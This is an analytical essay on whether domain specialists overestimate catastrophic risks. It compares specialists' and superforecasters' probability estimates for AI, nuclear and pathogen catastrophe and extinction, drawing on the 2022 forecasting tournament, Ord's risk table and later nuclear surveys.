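# Whether specialists overestimate the catastrophic risk they study

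## The question, the groups compared and the terms

Global catastrophic risks are dangers that could kill a large part or all of humanity. Researchers mostly discuss nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases. Existing estimates come from judgement, often that of people who specialise in one of these hazards.

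In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how people make predictions, put the same questions about catastrophic risks to specialists and to superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on questions whose answers are known within about two years. AI specialists gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, according to Hadshar's account, written with the institute. For extinction through nuclear weapons, the institute puts the median at 0.55% among nuclear specialists and 0.074% among superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

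The numbers fit equally well with specialists overestimating the danger they study and with superforecasters underestimating it. If specialists do overestimate it, any table built on their figures will too. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director allows that the experts may be biased towards high figures, or that the superforecasters may not know enough about the subject.

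### Risk budgets

A risk budget is a table that gives each hazard a probability, so that readers can compare them and see each one's share of the total. *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, contains a widely cited example that estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Ord puts the chance from AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each.

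A hazard's share is its probability divided by the sum over all hazards in the budget:

share of hazard *i* = *p*ᵢ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)

For those four hazards the sum is 0.1 + 0.0333 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.1353, and AI's share is 0.1 / 0.1353, or 74%. Ord's table has other rows too, and the essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* picks out two large ones, unforeseen human-made risks (1 in 30) and "other" human-made risks (1 in 50), which include nanotechnology and dystopian scenarios. Adding these and the smaller rows to the sum lowers AI's share to 53%, even though the estimate for AI is still 0.1.

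| Hazard | Ord's probability, next 100 years | Share among the first four | Share among all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 74% | 53% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 25% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | – | 0.5% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | – | 0.05% |
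| Unforeseen risks of human making | 1 in 30 | – | 18% |
| Other risks of human making | 1 in 50 | – | 11% |

Ord's overall figure is 1 in 6, or about 17%. The *Critical review of The Precipice* breaks this down into roughly ten percentage points for AI and three for engineered pandemics, with most of the rest coming from the unforeseen and "other" rows. The eight rows add up to 19%, partly because Ord rounds and partly because adding them double-counts futures in which two of the hazards would each have been enough to cause a catastrophe. The discrepancy matters little at probabilities this small.

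Ord made all the estimates in this table rather than collecting one from each field, as a comparison with the tournament shows. Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war is less than a fifth of what the nuclear specialists gave in 2022, even though Ord was estimating a broader outcome over a longer period. For AI, Ord's estimate is higher, at 10% compared with the AI specialists' 3%. Evidence that nuclear specialists exaggerate therefore wouldn't show that Ord's estimate for nuclear war is too high.

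Ord asks readers to treat the figures as showing the right order of magnitude, and says that each could easily be three times higher or lower. That margin is wide enough for AI and engineered pandemics to swap ranks, but far too narrow for AI and nuclear war to do so, because their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* finds even a factor of three surprisingly confident for such a subject. It also notes that Ord never states exactly what the AI row covers. The row might include only systems that seize power against their makers' wishes, or also systems that obey a malicious owner or upset the nuclear balance as a side effect. The table is also becoming dated, since Ord estimated in a later talk that about five years of changes had accumulated since the book's text was final.

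Some critics would exclude the AI row. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls forecasts of this kind "far too unreliable to be useful". This is a different complaint from exaggeration, because readers can correct for a consistent overestimate if they know its size, but not for errors that vary unpredictably.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

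In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant an event that kills more than 10% of living humans within five years, or about 800 million people at today's population. Extinction meant a fall in the human population to below 5,000. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia in which billions of people go on living. An AI takeover that killed no one might count as an existential catastrophe without meeting either of the tournament's definitions. Ord's period also ends in 2120, about twenty years after the tournament's.

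The choice of outcome can reverse a ranking of risks. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. These estimates are consistent, because it is easier to imagine a nuclear war killing a tenth of humanity than killing everyone. Several forecasters in the tournament argued that a war between great powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live on remote islands or in Arctic tundra that nobody would have reason to target. A budget that used Ord's figure for AI (10%, existential catastrophe) and the superforecasters' figure for nuclear weapons (4%, catastrophe) would show AI well ahead, even though the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first when asked about catastrophe in both cases.

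How much groups disagree can also depend on the question. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a later project with 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population together with a large drop in wellbeing, the worried group answered 40% and the sceptics 30%. Quoting only one of these comparisons would badly misrepresent how far apart the groups are.

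### Specialists, outsiders and the gap between them

A specialist, or domain expert, is someone who works on or researches the hazard in question. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which relies on the tournament's forecasts of biological disaster, describes the participating experts as typically coming from academic departments, research laboratories and think tanks.

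Specialists can be compared with several kinds of outsider, each of which differs from them in different ways. Specialists in another field, such as a nuclear expert estimating the risk from AI, have a similar professional background but lack knowledge of the particular hazard. Superforecasters usually know less about the hazard, have a tested record, and did not choose a career in studying disasters. Their record covers only short-range questions, so it is at best suggestive of their accuracy about 2100. The public has neither the knowledge nor the record. "The public" is a loose term here, since Williams notes that the people who answered the survey alongside the tournament were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. The tournament also included general existential-risk experts, who study such dangers as a class and are hard to classify as either specialists or outsiders.

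The own-field gap puts the comparison into one number. It is the specialists' median estimate of their own hazard divided by the median of a named group of outsiders:

own-field gap = specialists' median / outsiders' median

A gap of 1 means the two groups agree, and a gap above 1 means the specialists are more worried than the outsiders. Each comparison should name the outsiders because the answer depends heavily on who they are. For nuclear extinction by 2100, the gap is 7.4 against superforecasters (0.55% / 0.074%) and 2.9 against specialists in other fields, whose median was 0.19%. Against the public, whose median was 2%, the gap is about 0.3, which makes the nuclear specialists look complacent.

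It makes sense to compare medians because answers to these questions differ by many orders of magnitude, and a mean would mostly reflect the highest answer. If nine forecasters say 0.1% and a tenth says 50%, the mean is about 5%, which none of them believes, while the median is 0.1%. A geometric mean is less affected by the high answer, but it becomes zero if anyone says exactly zero, as a few participants did.

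The median has its own drawbacks. It hides the spread of answers and can change sharply when the group is small, and there were only thirteen nuclear specialists. The medians for separate causes also need not add up to the median for all causes. The superforecasters' medians for extinction through AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural causes add up to about 0.47%, but when the institute asked them about extinction from any cause, their median was 1%. AI's share of the risk is therefore 81% if calculated from the sum, but 38% if calculated from the answer about any cause.

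### The argument in four steps

The case for distrusting risk budgets on account of the specialists' pessimism runs like this:

1. Specialists give their own hazard a higher probability than outsiders do.
2. The excess is error on the specialists' part.
3. The error is about equally large in every field.
4. Therefore people should put less trust in AI's place at the top of risk budgets, or in risk budgets generally.

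Each step can be wrong even if the others are right. Checking whether specialists give higher figures requires comparing their estimates with those of each outside group for each hazard, and the nuclear example shows that the answer can depend on which group they are compared with. A pattern that appears in one tournament might also be missing from other surveys, which recruited their specialists differently.

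Even a large and consistent gap does not show which group is wrong. People who already think a hazard likely may be the ones who choose to study it, in which case the specialists' median would have been high before they did any research. Their agreement with each other would then be weaker evidence, but they would not necessarily be mistaken, because people may also enter a field for good reasons. The outsiders' estimates could equally be too low. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found specialists and superforecasters about equally accurate on them overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters especially, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models' test scores are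 a long way from human extinction, so this hardly vindicates the specialists' 3%, but it does make it harder to assume that the superforecasters' figure is correct.

Whether specialists in different fields err equally depends first on how the error is measured. As a ratio, the gaps are almost the same: AI specialists' estimate of extinction risk from AI is 7.9 times the superforecasters' estimate, and nuclear specialists' estimate of extinction risk from nuclear weapons is 7.4 times. In percentage points, the AI specialists are 2.6 above the superforecasters and the nuclear specialists only 0.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* uses percentage points, so it describes the two sides as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The ratio is the relevant measure for shares, since a share is itself a ratio. But equal gaps don't imply equal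 errors, because the superforecasters may be wrong too. If they are nearly right about nuclear war and far too low about AI, the nuclear specialists exaggerate seriously and the AI specialists hardly at all.

The conclusion combines the claim that all budgets run high with the claim that AI in particular ranks too high, and the two need different support. If every figure in a budget is eight times too high, dividing them all by eight shrinks the total but leaves each hazard's share and rank unchanged. AI ranks too high only if its figure is inflated by more than those of the hazards near it. A critic who says that all budgets run high needs the error to be equal everywhere, but an equal error counts against the claim about AI's rank. Both claims also assume a budget that takes each hazard's figure from specialists in that hazard, which Ord's does not.

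## A 2022 tournament that put the same questions to specialists in several fields

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people were quoting the figures in *The Precipice* even though they came from a single philosopher, and that nobody had asked a large group of experts about all of these hazards together. The organisers also wanted to know whether people who study a hazard worry about it more than the public or other experts do.

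Every participant had to answer the main questions about catastrophe and extinction, whatever their own field, so nuclear specialists estimated the risk from AI and AI specialists estimated the risk from nuclear weapons. Participants also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions, on topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run.

### How the tournament worked

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then formed teams of superforecasters and separate teams of experts from all the fields, and asked them to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers combined these into mixed teams. In the fourth, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and updated again.

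Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and wrote more than five million words in total. The organisers paid cash prizes for the comments and explanations that team-mates voted most useful. Even so, few people changed their minds. Karger followed the discussions as they happened and thought some were excellent, while others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In some discussions, an expert cited Ord's book as the basis for a forecast, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. If many experts relied on Ord, their medians are not independent support for his table.

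For the shorter-range questions, the organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They calculated these with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their highest expected payment when they state what they really believe. Such bonuses don't work for questions about 2100, since few people will change their answer for a small payment in 78 years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

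The organisers instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Suppose a participant thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. They enter 10% as their own forecast, then predict the answers of the two groups, perhaps 3% for the superforecasters and 12% for the experts. The organisers reward only the predictions about the two groups, according to how close they are to the groups' real answers, which the participant can't see.

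The method assumes that the other group is careful and fairly accurate. A participant who believes this will try to work out what the evidence supports and expect the group to reach the same answer. Karger acknowledged that the method depends heavily on the choice of group. Someone who had to predict a random New Yorker's answer to a complicated question might do best to say 50%. The method also fails when participants think the group is biased, because they then earn the most by entering a figure they don't believe.

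Karger and colleagues had tested reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what superforecasters would say, on 1,500 members of the public using short-range questions. A third were paid under this method, a third were paid for accuracy, and a third received no reward for accuracy. The first two groups did about equally well, and both did better than the third. That is encouraging for questions that resolve soon, but it can't show that the method works for 2100. The tournament's published medians mostly come from participants' own forecasts, so reciprocal scoring affected them only indirectly.

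People who did well at reciprocal scoring tended to give lower estimates of risk. Hadshar compares the top fifth of each group with the whole group. Among AI specialists, the median estimate for extinction through AI was 0.24% for the top fifth and 3% for the whole group. Among superforecasters, it was 0.088% for the top fifth and 0.38% for the whole group. The specialists' median was therefore 2.7 times the superforecasters' among top scorers, compared with about 8 times for the full groups.

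Nobody knows whether a high score goes with accuracy about the distant future, so this is not a strong reason to distrust the AI specialists' 3%. The top fifth of AI specialists was also only five people. Superforecasters were no better than experts at predicting experts' answers. They scored higher because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, who are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. A specialist with a low estimate may likewise find it easier to guess that superforecasters will answer low, without being any closer to the truth.

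### The medians for each hazard

Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, explains that the organisers kept the questions on catastrophe and extinction through pathogens out of the main tournament because they feared that detailed discussion might produce information useful to someone planning an attack. They asked these questions in separate surveys before and after the tournament, and did not ask for reasons. The table therefore uses the later survey for pathogens and the final stage of the tournament for AI and nuclear weapons.

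| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists in the hazard | Superforecasters | Own-field gap against superforecasters | Specialists in other fields | General existential-risk experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe** | | | | | | |
| AI | 12% (30 people) | 2.13% (88) | 5.6 | – | – | – |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% (13) | 4% (88) | 2.0 | 8% (45) | 7.24% (15) | 10% (478) |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% (7) | 0.8% (73) | 3.8 | – | – | – |
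| Natural pathogens | 0.85% (7) | 1% (73) | 0.85 | – | – | – |
| **Extinction** | | | | | | |
| AI | 3% (29) | 0.38% (88) | 7.9 | – | – | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.55% (13) | 0.074% (88) | 7.4 | 0.19% (44) | 0.7% (14) | 2% (478) |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% (7) | 0.01% (73) | 100 | – | – | – |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% (7) | 0.0018% (73) | 5.6 | – | – | – |

The specialists' median is higher than the superforecasters' in seven of the eight rows and slightly lower in the other, catastrophe through natural pathogens. The ratio of the specialists' median to the superforecasters' is at most 6 for catastrophe and at least 5 for extinction, and it reaches 100 for extinction through engineered pathogens.

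Dividing a group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure shows roughly how likely the group thinks it is that a disaster which kills a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone. The ratio of two medians needn't match what any one person believes. For AI, the result is 25% among specialists and 18% among superforecasters, so they disagree mainly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. For nuclear weapons it is 7% and 2%, and for engineered pathogens 33% and just over 1%. Most of the hundredfold gap between the extinction figures for engineered pathogens therefore comes from disagreement about whether a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone, and much less from disagreement about whether one will happen.

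The Forecasting Research Institute suggests a similar explanation for nuclear weapons. The two groups may disagree more about nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight, than about the chance of nuclear conflict. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, and others doubted that even a global war would. The answers on nuclear use fit this explanation. Specialists put the chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030 at 4.5% and superforecasters at 4%, although only four nuclear specialists answered.

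The gaps between specialists and superforecasters also depend on the date. For extinction by 2100, they are nearly the same for AI and nuclear weapons. For extinction by 2050, AI specialists gave 1.1% and superforecasters 0.03%, a ratio of 37, while the ratio for nuclear weapons was 12. For 2030, the ratios were 200 for AI and 20 for nuclear weapons, though the probabilities are so small (the superforecasters' median for AI was one in a million) that the ratios may reflect how people write down tiny probabilities as much as what they believe. Still, any argument from the tournament that AI and nuclear specialists exaggerate by the same factor depends on using the 2100 forecasts.

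#### Pathogens

The hundredfold gap in extinction estimates for engineered pathogens is the largest in the table and also the least reliable, since it depends on seven specialists. The gap was nearer tenfold before the tournament, but between the two surveys the superforecasters' median fell by about a factor of ten and the specialists' rose slightly. Williams checked whether people dropping out had caused these changes and found the same pattern among those who answered both surveys.

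The main tournament did include questions about a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. Specialists gave a 10.25% chance for an engineered pathogen and 8.14% for a natural one, while superforecasters gave 4% and 3.63%. The specialists' figures were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high, ratios much closer to the one for nuclear catastrophe than to 100. Several teams calculated that the historical rate of such epidemics would imply a 20–24% chance of a natural one by 2100, well above even the specialists' estimate. Most forecasters who explained the difference cited vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance.

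Williams also found that the specialists were not consistently more worried about the events that might lead to a disaster. They expected slightly fewer laboratory escapes that kill more than 1,000 people by 2050 (a median of 0.5, compared with the superforecasters' 0.68), but more bioweapon attacks that kill over 1,000 (3.4 compared with 2). For attacks that kill over 100,000, the specialists' median was zero, while the superforecasters expected 0.15 by states and 0.038 by other groups. Yet the specialists gave a far higher probability of extinction, which is odd for the group that expected fewer very large attacks. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to the specific events, or that the specialists had in mind routes to extinction that the questions didn't cover, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. The questions also covered different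 periods, and a specialist might expect most of the danger to come after 2050.

#### Climate change

The call for applicants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, listed climate as one of four main subjects. Karger also lists it among the tournament's topics, and the organisers recruited nine climate specialists. But they never asked for the probability that climate change would cause a catastrophe or extinction. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* lists the extinction questions as AI, nuclear weapons, non-anthropogenic causes such as asteroids, and extinction from any cause. Williams lists the human-made risks covered as AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens. The tournament therefore can't show how far climate specialists' estimates of climate risk differ from other participants', and a budget that includes climate has to take that figure from another source.

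### Comparing specialists with other specialists

Specialists in other fields are a better comparison than superforecasters for testing whether people exaggerate the hazard they study, because those specialists are also experts who joined the same tournament.

Specialists in other fields gave the same median for nuclear catastrophe by 2100 as the nuclear specialists, 8%. Their medians for the earlier dates were higher than the nuclear specialists', at 1.4% compared with 1% for 2030 and 4% compared with 3.4% for 2050. For 2100, the general existential-risk experts gave a median of 7.24% and the public 10%. Only the superforecasters, at 4%, were far from the other groups. Nuclear specialists therefore appear to double the risk when compared with the superforecasters, but don't appear to exaggerate it when compared with the other three groups.

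Extinction gives some support to an own-field effect. The other specialists' median, 0.19%, splits the gap of 7.4 between nuclear specialists and superforecasters into two parts:

0.55 / 0.074 = (0.55 / 0.19) × (0.19 / 0.074) ≈ 2.9 × 2.6 ≈ 7.4

Only the factor of 2.9, which separates nuclear specialists from experts in other fields, could come from working on nuclear weapons. The factor of 2.6 separates those other experts from superforecasters. For catastrophe, the corresponding factors are 1 and 2, so none of the gap comes from the specialists' own field. Even the 2.9 might not be exaggeration, since nuclear specialists may know something about the effects of a nuclear war that other experts don't. General existential-risk experts, who don't specialise in nuclear weapons either, gave a slightly higher figure (0.7%) than the nuclear specialists.

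Hadshar and Williams compare the AI and pathogen specialists only with superforecasters, but there is some indirect evidence of what other experts thought about AI. The median for extinction from any cause was 6% among all 80 experts, so about half of them answered 6% or more. Only 32 were AI specialists, so some of these high answers must have come from other fields. Many probably did, because the AI specialists' own median for extinction through AI was only 3%. Nuclear weapons are unlikely to explain the high answers, since no group of experts had a median above 0.7% for nuclear extinction, and Williams reports that every type of expert thought pathogens less dangerous than AI or nuclear weapons. AI is therefore the most likely explanation, although some people may have been thinking of dangers that the questions didn't name. If AI is the explanation, experts in other fields also put its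 risk well above the superforecasters' 0.38%, and the AI specialists' estimate was less than 7.9 times theirs.

Williams's statement about the ranking of pathogens fits the table for catastrophe but not for extinction. For catastrophe, the biorisk specialists' figures for the two kinds of pathogen add up to 3.85%, well below the nuclear specialists' 8% and the AI specialists' 12%. For extinction, the biorisk specialists' combined figure is 1.01%, almost twice the nuclear specialists' 0.55%. The statement could still be true if the biorisk specialists gave higher figures for nuclear weapons and AI than for pathogens. But a risk budget that takes each hazard's figure from its own specialists would rank pathogens second for extinction, ahead of nuclear weapons. The superforecasters' figures put pathogens third, at 0.012% for both kinds together.

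Changing the comparison group also affects the hazards differently. The extinction gaps for AI and nuclear weapons are almost equal when specialists are compared with superforecasters. When they are compared with the public, whose median was 2% for both hazards, the gap is 1.5 for AI specialists but only 0.3 for nuclear specialists. The public's answers are a poor standard, though, because they depended heavily on how the organisers asked. Karger reports that the same people put the probability of extinction from AI at one in 30 million after seeing a list of known, unlikely events and their probabilities.

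### People who rated one hazard high tended to rate the others high

The organisers found that participants' estimates were correlated across hazards, so someone who gave a high probability to a biological disaster was also likely to give high probabilities to nuclear war and an AI disaster. Karger thinks a general belief about how fragile the world is may explain this. A person who expects governments to respond badly to a crisis has reason to worry about all of these dangers, even if the dangers have little else in common.

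This makes the own-field gap harder to interpret. Suppose an AI specialist puts the risk from AI at 10% and the risk from nuclear weapons at 2%, while an outsider puts them at 1% and 0.2%. The specialist's estimates are ten times as high for both hazards, so the gap on AI comes from a general difference in outlook, not from specialising in AI. If specialising did raise people's estimates of their own hazard, specialists would exceed outsiders by a larger factor on that hazard than on the others.

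It also means the gaps for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens are not three separate pieces of evidence. If the tournament attracted experts who think the world is fragile, they would have given higher estimates than the superforecasters for every human-made hazard, and the same difference between the groups would appear in all three gaps.

The correlation doesn't show who is right. Some forecasters may be too pessimistic about everything and others too optimistic, or the risks may really be connected, and Karger said the organisers can't tell which explanation is correct. Better AI, for example, might make it easier to design a pathogen or might upset the nuclear balance, so a forecaster who expects rapid progress in AI would have good reason to raise all three estimates.

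General pessimism can't explain everything, because the experts were no more pessimistic than the superforecasters about non-anthropogenic extinction, giving it a 0.004% chance compared with the superforecasters' 0.0043%. Karger had thought the experts might be more worried about everything, perhaps because they were worse at handling small probabilities, and takes this result as evidence against that. The result is good evidence that experts can give a very low number when they have a record of past events to work from, but weaker evidence about their judgement on AI, where there is no such record and a person's general outlook has much more influence on the answer.

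### Who took part

The organisers contacted organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and research laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied to join as experts. Two analysts classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. According to the institute's full report, the organisers chose 80 people: 32 AI specialists, 15 general existential-risk experts, 12 biorisk specialists, 12 nuclear specialists and 9 climate specialists. Other publications from the tournament count 13 nuclear and 14 biorisk specialists. The AI group was the largest because the tournament had more questions about AI.

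Karger calls this a convenience sample, meaning people who were available and willing to take part. The organisers do not claim that it represents experts in any of these fields. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members consider existential risk, particularly from AI, one of the world's most important problems. One call for applicants appeared on the movement's online forum.

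This probably pushed the experts' medians up. When a reader asked about the biorisk specialists, the organisers replied that they would expect this group to be more worried about catastrophe than people at an ordinary conference on global health security. Eight of the fourteen biorisk specialists were graduate students. Of all the experts, 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk.

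Other kinds of selection may have had the opposite effect. Karger suggests that the most worried specialists may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend about 50 hours on forecasting. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks weren't real. If others stayed away for the same reason, those who took part were more worried than superforecasters generally, and the true gap between the groups is larger than the tournament found.

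The dropout rate was also high among experts, at 51%, compared with 19% for superforecasters. Yet the nuclear catastrophe figures include 73 of the 80 experts, so the final medians presumably include the last answers of people who had already dropped out. Karger thinks the dropouts make it hard to measure how much people changed their minds but have little effect on the medians. Hadshar's figures allow a partial check for AI. Among those who also answered the survey after the tournament, the median for AI extinction was 2% for 21 AI specialists and 0.225% for 78 superforecasters. Both medians are lower than those for the full groups, but the ratio between them is similar. The specialists' median is 8.9 times the superforecasters', compared with 7.9 times in the full groups.

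The small number of specialists is a more serious problem for nuclear weapons and pathogens. If the 13 nuclear specialists had been a random sample of their field, a 95% confidence interval for the field's median would have to stretch from their third-lowest answer to their third-highest. For the seven biorisk specialists, it would have to stretch from the lowest answer to the highest.

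## Nuclear, biological and climate specialists in other surveys

Later surveys reached more nuclear and biorisk specialists than the 2022 tournament did, found them by other routes and mostly asked about smaller disasters.

### Nuclear war

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, with the Open Nuclear Network, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risk, surveyed 110 nuclear specialists, 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The main question was how likely it is that, by 2045, nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The specialists' median was 5%, the superforecasters' 1% and the public's 10%, so the own-field gap is 5 against superforecasters and 0.5 against the public. As in the tournament, the specialists fell between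 the other two groups.

Ten million deaths is about an eightieth of the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, so the probabilities should be higher than the tournament's. The specialists' median was higher, at 5% compared with the 3.4% that nuclear specialists had given for a catastrophe by 2050. The superforecasters' median was lower, at 1% compared with 1.825%. The two surveys used different samples, two years apart, and their deadlines differ by five years, so these changes don't necessarily mean that anyone contradicted themselves. But they show how much a group's median can vary. The ratio of the specialists' median to the superforecasters' grew from 1.9 to 5, more because the superforecasters' figure fell than because the specialists' rose.

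The organisers found specialists through professional networks, the staff pages of relevant organisations and the author lists of reports. They also asked people to nominate two colleagues who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. They emailed 514 specialists. Participants needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 met this requirement and 110 completed the first survey. Networks working on nuclear policy and security advertised the survey, whereas the tournament had recruited partly through organisations concerned with existential risk. People still chose whether to take part. Most worked in universities or think tanks, and very few came from Eastern Europe or East Asia, which Williams and colleagues call disappointing given the importance of Russia, China and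 the two Koreas.

The specialists' answers varied by far more than the gap between the two groups' medians. The middle half of their answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%, compared with 0.15% to 2.3% for the superforecasters. At least a quarter of the specialists therefore gave the superforecasters' median or less, and an answer of 2% fell within the middle half of both groups.

Neither age nor years of experience predicted a specialist's answer, which suggests that long exposure to the subject doesn't make people more fearful, although the entry requirement excluded complete beginners. People who worked for governments tended to give lower estimates and people in advocacy organisations higher ones, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. Specialists and superforecasters didn't differ significantly in their views on deterrence, retaliation, disarmament or nuclear energy, so disagreement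 on these subjects is not an obvious explanation for the gap between their estimates.

Forecasts of particular events before 2030 help to locate the disagreement.

| Event before 2030 | Specialists | Superforecasters | Own-field gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental detonation of a nuclear weapon | 1% | 0.05% | 20 |
| Detonation by a state that wrongly believes it is under attack | 1.3% | 0.1% | 13 |
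| Deliberate detonation, other than a test | 1% | 0.5% | 2 |
| 500 deaths in a year in fighting between India and Pakistan | 20% | 6.5% | 3.1 |
| 500 deaths in a year in fighting between Russia and the US | 5% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 19% | 1.3 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% | 0.8 |
| Another state acquires nuclear weapons | 1% | 5% | 0.2 |

The specialists were less worried than the superforecasters about the spread of nuclear weapons to new states, and only slightly more worried about Taiwan. People who exaggerated every danger in their field would not answer like this. The two groups differed most on accidents, but the median respondent in both said that an accidental detonation wouldn't change their estimate of a catastrophe. Several of the specialists' medians are exactly 1%, which many people may use to mean "very unlikely", while superforecasters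 have more practice with figures like 0.05%.

#### Specialists in one nuclear rivalry compared with the rest

The same survey allows a small test of the own-field effect among nuclear specialists. Each specialist chose one regional rivalry, based on their expertise, and answered detailed questions about it. All of them also estimated how likely each rivalry was to be the main cause of a nuclear catastrophe, if one happened. Specialists who chose the Korean Peninsula gave it a median of 28%, and the others gave it 20%. The corresponding medians were 15% and 10% for the China–US rivalry, 25% and 20% for Russia–NATO, and 15% in both groups for India–Pakistan.

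Only the Korean difference is statistically significant, and only 15 people chose that rivalry. Someone would have to raise their estimate of the Korean risk by a little over half, and leave the others unchanged, to move Korea's share from 20% to 28%. This effect is modest compared with a factor of five. It fits the tournament's result for nuclear catastrophe, where specialists in other fields gave the same median as the nuclear specialists. In both cases, most of the gap disappears when specialists are compared with other specialists, which suggests that the gap has more to do with the difference between specialists and superforecasters than with anyone's particular subject.

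The survey also complicates the tournament's finding that people who predicted others' answers well gave lower estimates of risk. Participants were asked to predict the specialists' median probability of nuclear catastrophe. The third of specialists who did this worst gave a median of 25% themselves, compared with 0.5% for the middle third and 2% for the best third. Part of this gap is expected, because someone who believes 25% will often assume that colleagues agree, and will score badly if the median is 5%. But on the questions about 2030, specialists who were better at predicting their colleagues' answers tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe.

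#### Older surveys and a set of workshops

A 1997 survey that Philip Tetlock described in a book on expert judgement found no gap between nuclear specialists and laypeople. Williams and colleagues report that the median probability given for the use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 was 29% among 11 nuclear specialists and 30% among 23 laypeople who followed current affairs. Any use in combat counted, even of a single weapon. These laypeople resemble the tournament's public more than its superforecasters, and nuclear specialists have not looked alarmist compared with the public in the later surveys either. Two other polls, of 79 specialists in 2005 and 50 in 2015, asked only specialists, so they can't show a gap.

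*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports what looks like contrary evidence. In 2024 its researchers held workshops on conflict with North Korea, Russia and China, with 36 participants, including forecasters, nuclear policy specialists and country specialists. Each workshop considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that a crisis would escalate from one threshold to the next: a hundred more deaths, a nuclear alert, nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use and finally an attack on a US state. They could also allow for crises that skipped thresholds.

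The researchers found no relationship between people's expertise and their estimates. But the estimates varied enormously, partly because small disagreements about each step multiply. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance arrives at one in 100,000 for the whole sequence, while someone who gives each step 1% arrives at one in ten billion. In one of the Chinese scenarios, the highest and lowest estimates were twenty orders of magnitude apart.

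With so much variation, a fivefold gap would be very hard to see. Suppose that 12 of the 36 participants were forecasters, and that answers within each group had a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The standard error of the difference between the groups' average answers, on a logarithmic scale, would be

2 × √(1/12 + 1/24) ≈ 0.7 orders of magnitude

which is itself a factor of five. The workshops could easily have missed a gap as large as the one in the 2024 survey, so they are weak evidence against it.

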